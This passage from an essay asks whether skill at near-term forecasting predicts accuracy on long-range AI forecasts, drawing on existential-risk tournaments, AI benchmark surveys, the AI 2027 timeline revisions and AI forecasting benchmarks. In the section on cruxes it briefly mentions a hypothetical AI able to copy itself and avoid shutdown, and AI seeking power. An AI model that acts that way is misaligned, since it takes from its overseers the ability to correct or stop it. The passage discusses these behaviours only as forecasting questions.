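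If human-level AI arrives around 2028, Legg may deserve some credit for foresight, but with enough forecasters, somebody will name the right decade by luck. If the 88 dates before 2100 in Armstrong and Sotala's collection follow a rough bell curve with a standard deviation of 26 years, a decade near the middle contains about 13 of them. Someone who keeps predicting AI "twenty years from now" will also be right eventually.

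Suppose, with invented numbers, that one forecaster in ten is skilled, and that skilled forecasters have a 50% chance of naming the right decade while the others have a 15% chance. A forecaster who names the right decade has a 27% chance of being skilled. Two more successes on independent questions with the same odds would raise that to about 80%. Legg's miss on proto-AGI and Kokotajlo's graded claims therefore deserve at least as much attention as anyone's date for AGI, because they provide evidence about skill before the AGI forecasts can be checked.

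## Does skill at near-term forecasts carry over to long-range ones?

Kokotajlo's good record on the years to 2024 is evidence about the reliability of his date for AGI only if people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades. If they do, we could trust the long-range views of whoever has the best short-range record. Nobody can check this directly for transformative technology, because the long-range outcomes are still decades away. But researchers can already check whether accurate short-range forecasters hold different views about the distant future than less accurate ones do, and whether near-term events would change anyone's mind about it.

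### The 2022 tournament

In June 2022, 169 people began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. Over four months they forecast both near-term developments and the risks to humanity by 2100, first alone and then in teams. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers plan to compare people's accuracy on questions that come due in 2024, 2030 and 2050. Because the forecasts for 2100 couldn't be scored in time to pay winners, they offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted what other participants would say.

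The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. They disagreed most about AI. Few people changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. The experts were also an unusual group. Readers of the Institute's announcement noted that 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI. About half the experts dropped out, and people who stay for months of debate about extinction may take the danger more seriously than their colleagues do.

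Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that supports their views when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the more and less worried forecasters may have expected much the same from AI over the next few years and disagreed about what would follow. In that case, even honest forecasters would have produced this pattern.

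### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The biggest surprises were in AI, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows. Three of the results below are scores on standard language-model tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is the gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

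| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Together, the results favour the experts' view of AI progress by perhaps 3 to 1. The ratio would be about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but they mostly reflect a single surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected.

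Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

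Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change or a rule that continued the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical participant from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile, but it still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

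### What a correlation near zero can show

The Forecasting Research Institute then compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither superforecasters who put the chance of extinction at 1% nor experts who put it at 6% can cite these results as support.

The result doesn't show that short-range skill is useless for long-range forecasting. With 169 people, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction. Measured accuracy also depends partly on luck, especially with only 38 questions, several of which share a cause. Suppose the true correlation between skill and concern about AI is 0.3, but three-quarters of the variation in measured accuracy is luck. The expected correlation is then 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15, which would be hard to distinguish from zero. The participants' skill may also have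 varied too little to reveal a clear pattern, since the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

A deeper problem, which more questions would not solve, is that the Institute correlated short-range accuracy with long-range views rather than long-range accuracy, because nobody knows yet which long-range views are accurate. Suppose the true risk is 5%, all the skilled forecasters say 5%, and half of the unskilled ones say 1% while the other half say 9%. Skill has carried over perfectly, yet the correlation between skill and estimated risk is zero, because both groups average 5%. In this example we could detect the skill by checking whether accurate forecasters agree with one another more than inaccurate ones do, though they could also agree because they share a mistake.

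The questions due in 2030 will be a better test, because researchers can then compare accuracy at two years with accuracy at eight. One of them asks whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Forecasting AI one year ahead

People who follow AI closely did better on the next year's benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. As Epoch AI describes them, most were fairly junior, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These were their median forecasts for the best AI scores at the end of the year:

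| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7%. This made forecasting easier for people who answered late, but predicting a rise from 24% to about 40% is still a good result.

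The forecasts about AI's effects were worse. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old. Epoch AI puts the figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Like the science-fiction writers, they were better at predicting what the technology could do than how society would respond.

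In the survey, forecasters who expected human-level machines after 2030 made slightly more accurate near-term forecasts than those who expected them by then, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree by decades about when AI will do everything, because only one of them thinks benchmarks measure most of what matters. The survey also had too few strong sceptics to test their accuracy, since only about a tenth of its forecasters expected human-level machines after 2040.

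The 2026 survey closed in January and its results are not due until the year ends, but in one case a good record for one year has already proved a poor guide to the next. Cotra, whose forecast of transformative AI relied on biological anchors, came third in the 2025 survey. She made new predictions in mid-January 2026, and by early March her forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already seemed clearly too low, as she reports in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She also discusses there her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, which she had decided was wrong before finding the evidence more ambiguous than she had thought.

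### "AI 2027" and its moving dates

A detailed scenario can show whether someone who is right about the first year is also right about the next few. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described AI that automates coding, then AI research, and develops into superintelligence by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

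In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded its own predictions by estimating how fast each measure had moved compared with the AI 2027 scenario. It estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, or 75% when averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

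By August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90%. Some of the apparent improvement may come from the project's decision to stop grading old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The project's largest error was in predicting public attention to AI. It also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects into a national effort, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario.

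This is a good record for such a specific story, but the grading mostly covers the part before AI greatly speeds up its own development. Someone could correctly predict how fast AI would learn to code and still be wrong about whether this would lead to an intelligence explosion. The dates that Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland gave over the following months show how uncertain they were about the later part. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The standard for a "superhuman AI researcher" is higher, because a company would have to prefer it to a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

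| When they gave the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Their dates had moved later during 2025, when the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had. In April 2026 they moved the dates earlier, mainly because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than they expected, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In less than a year, Lifland went from expecting the easier milestone in 2032 to expecting the harder one in 2027.

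The November change came mostly from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a factor that high by November at less than 4%.

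They were right to change their forecast after the surprise, and they admit that they don't know why their model was wrong. But the new date depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and at 1.3, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2. A few weeks earlier, Google DeepMind had also reported no significant acceleration. The forecast date moved by more than four years in eleven months, so people should plan for it to move again, in either direction.

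### A panel of experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has been collecting forecasts on new questions since June 2025 from a much larger group of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Its organisers intend to continue until 2028.

The organisers asked experts to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match to reality. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The experts' answer was 23%, which early summaries reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" could also be sure that most will choose something slower. The organisers corrected the wording after readers pointed out the mistake.

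Computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy experts gave similar answers. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups (8%) showed a significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Individuals disagreed much more than groups did. Asked whether AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, the median expert gave 60%, the most optimistic quarter at least 81% and the most pessimistic quarter at most 30%. An AI model solved one in September 2026. This favours someone who said 81% over someone who said 30% by nearly 3 to 1, and by more if the optimist also expected it soon. One such result is modest evidence, but many more of the panel's forecasts will resolve, and researchers will be able to check whether the people who were right had also made better one-year forecasts.

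### Looking for a question that would change minds

Near-term results can settle a long-range dispute only if the two sides expect different things in the near term. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to look for near-term questions on which the two sides' forecasts differed. Eleven were sceptics about the danger of AI, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were experts worried about it. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31.

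The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried experts' fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six experts who became less worried gave a reason from outside the project: politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

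The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Knowing the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert by only 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

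Even a good question may do little to narrow a disagreement, partly because the same news can push both sides in the same direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried expert's estimate would rise from 25% to 35% if METR found these abilities and fall to 10% if it didn't, while a sceptic's would rise from 1% to 4% or fall to 0.25%. Finding the abilities would widen the gap between them from 24 percentage points to 31. The gap would narrow only if METR didn't find them.

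The groups also cared about different evidence. The worried experts' best questions mostly concerned AI safety research, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or AI seeking power in practice. Ordinary progress in AI's abilities or its near-term effect on the economy would not have changed either group's view much. So the experts' better forecasts of mathematics scores in the 2022 tournament are weak evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

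Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried experts. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried expert expected this in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, not far below the worried experts' 40%.

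The Forecasting Research Institute traces much of the remaining dispute to starting assumptions. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried experts began from the extinctions of large animals after humans arrived on their continents. The disagreement is close to the old argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky over whether to forecast from reference classes or from causes. A few more years of accurate forecasts on other subjects won't settle the dispute.

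However, 22 people could easily have missed a better question, and the organisers invited readers to find one. They also noted that no single question is likely, in expectation, to close a very large gap. If such a question existed, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

### Can AI forecasters help?

AI systems can answer far more questions than people can, so they might eventually be a better way to study long-range forecasting skill. For now, tests of their forecasting are also short-range. One is ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test. In July 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, led by one from the company Cassi AI, had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

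In an earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the Forecasting Research Institute had extrapolated the trend and expected parity in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. So the extrapolation worked well here over about a year. But "indistinguishable" means only that the data didn't reveal a difference. The superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, and the Institute used statistical adjustments to compare them with systems that answered different questions two years later.

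Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected to this in *Not So Fast*. It argued that the 2024 forecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. It also suspected some AI systems of copying prediction markets, because ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on some questions. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received.

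Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about copying is serious. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. None clearly beat the market price after allowing for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median didn't either, though it and Cassi's system came close. Copying a well-informed price is a sensible way to forecast next month's news, but it offers little help with 2055, for which there is rarely a good price to copy.

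Metaculus has people and bots answer the same new questions and hides the people's answers from the bots, which avoids both the old human baseline and the copying of human forecasts. In early 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points per question on 99 questions, a difference that could easily be luck. A year earlier, the professionals led by 20 points. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. If the bots give the right answer 50%, a 20-point lead corresponds to the professionals giving it 61%, and a 1.25-point lead to their giving it 50.6%.

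This is faster progress than Good Judgment's article suggests when it describes the professionals as leading by a large margin in all of these contests. Individual professionals still did very well, with nine of the ten beating every bot. But all the questions had answers by May 2026, so the contest measured skill over weeks or months.

Scott Alexander asks in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* whether AI forecasters will soon level off near the best humans, because events are not much more predictable than that, or far surpass them. If AI far surpasses people on questions a few months ahead, some of what looked like chance at that range was human error. That would give some reason to hope for better long-range forecasts, but the limit on accuracy could still be much lower at thirty years than at three months.

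Researchers could test this without waiting thirty years by using models trained only on old text. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times has tried a short version, testing an AI system on American interest-rate decisions going back to November 2024, with controls to stop it from using anything it had learned about later events. The system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices.

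Researchers could train several models of different ability only on text written by 1990, then ask each to forecast 1991 and 2020. If the models that did best on 1991 also did best on 2020, that would be direct evidence that short-range skill carries over, at least for machines. However, a few misdated documents or modern footnotes could give away the answers, and researchers who know what happened might choose questions that seem obvious only now, such as whether people would carry telephones everywhere. They would also need enough text from before 1990 to train a capable model. Even if they avoided these problems, the result would cover only one thirty-year period, in which no transformative technology arrived.
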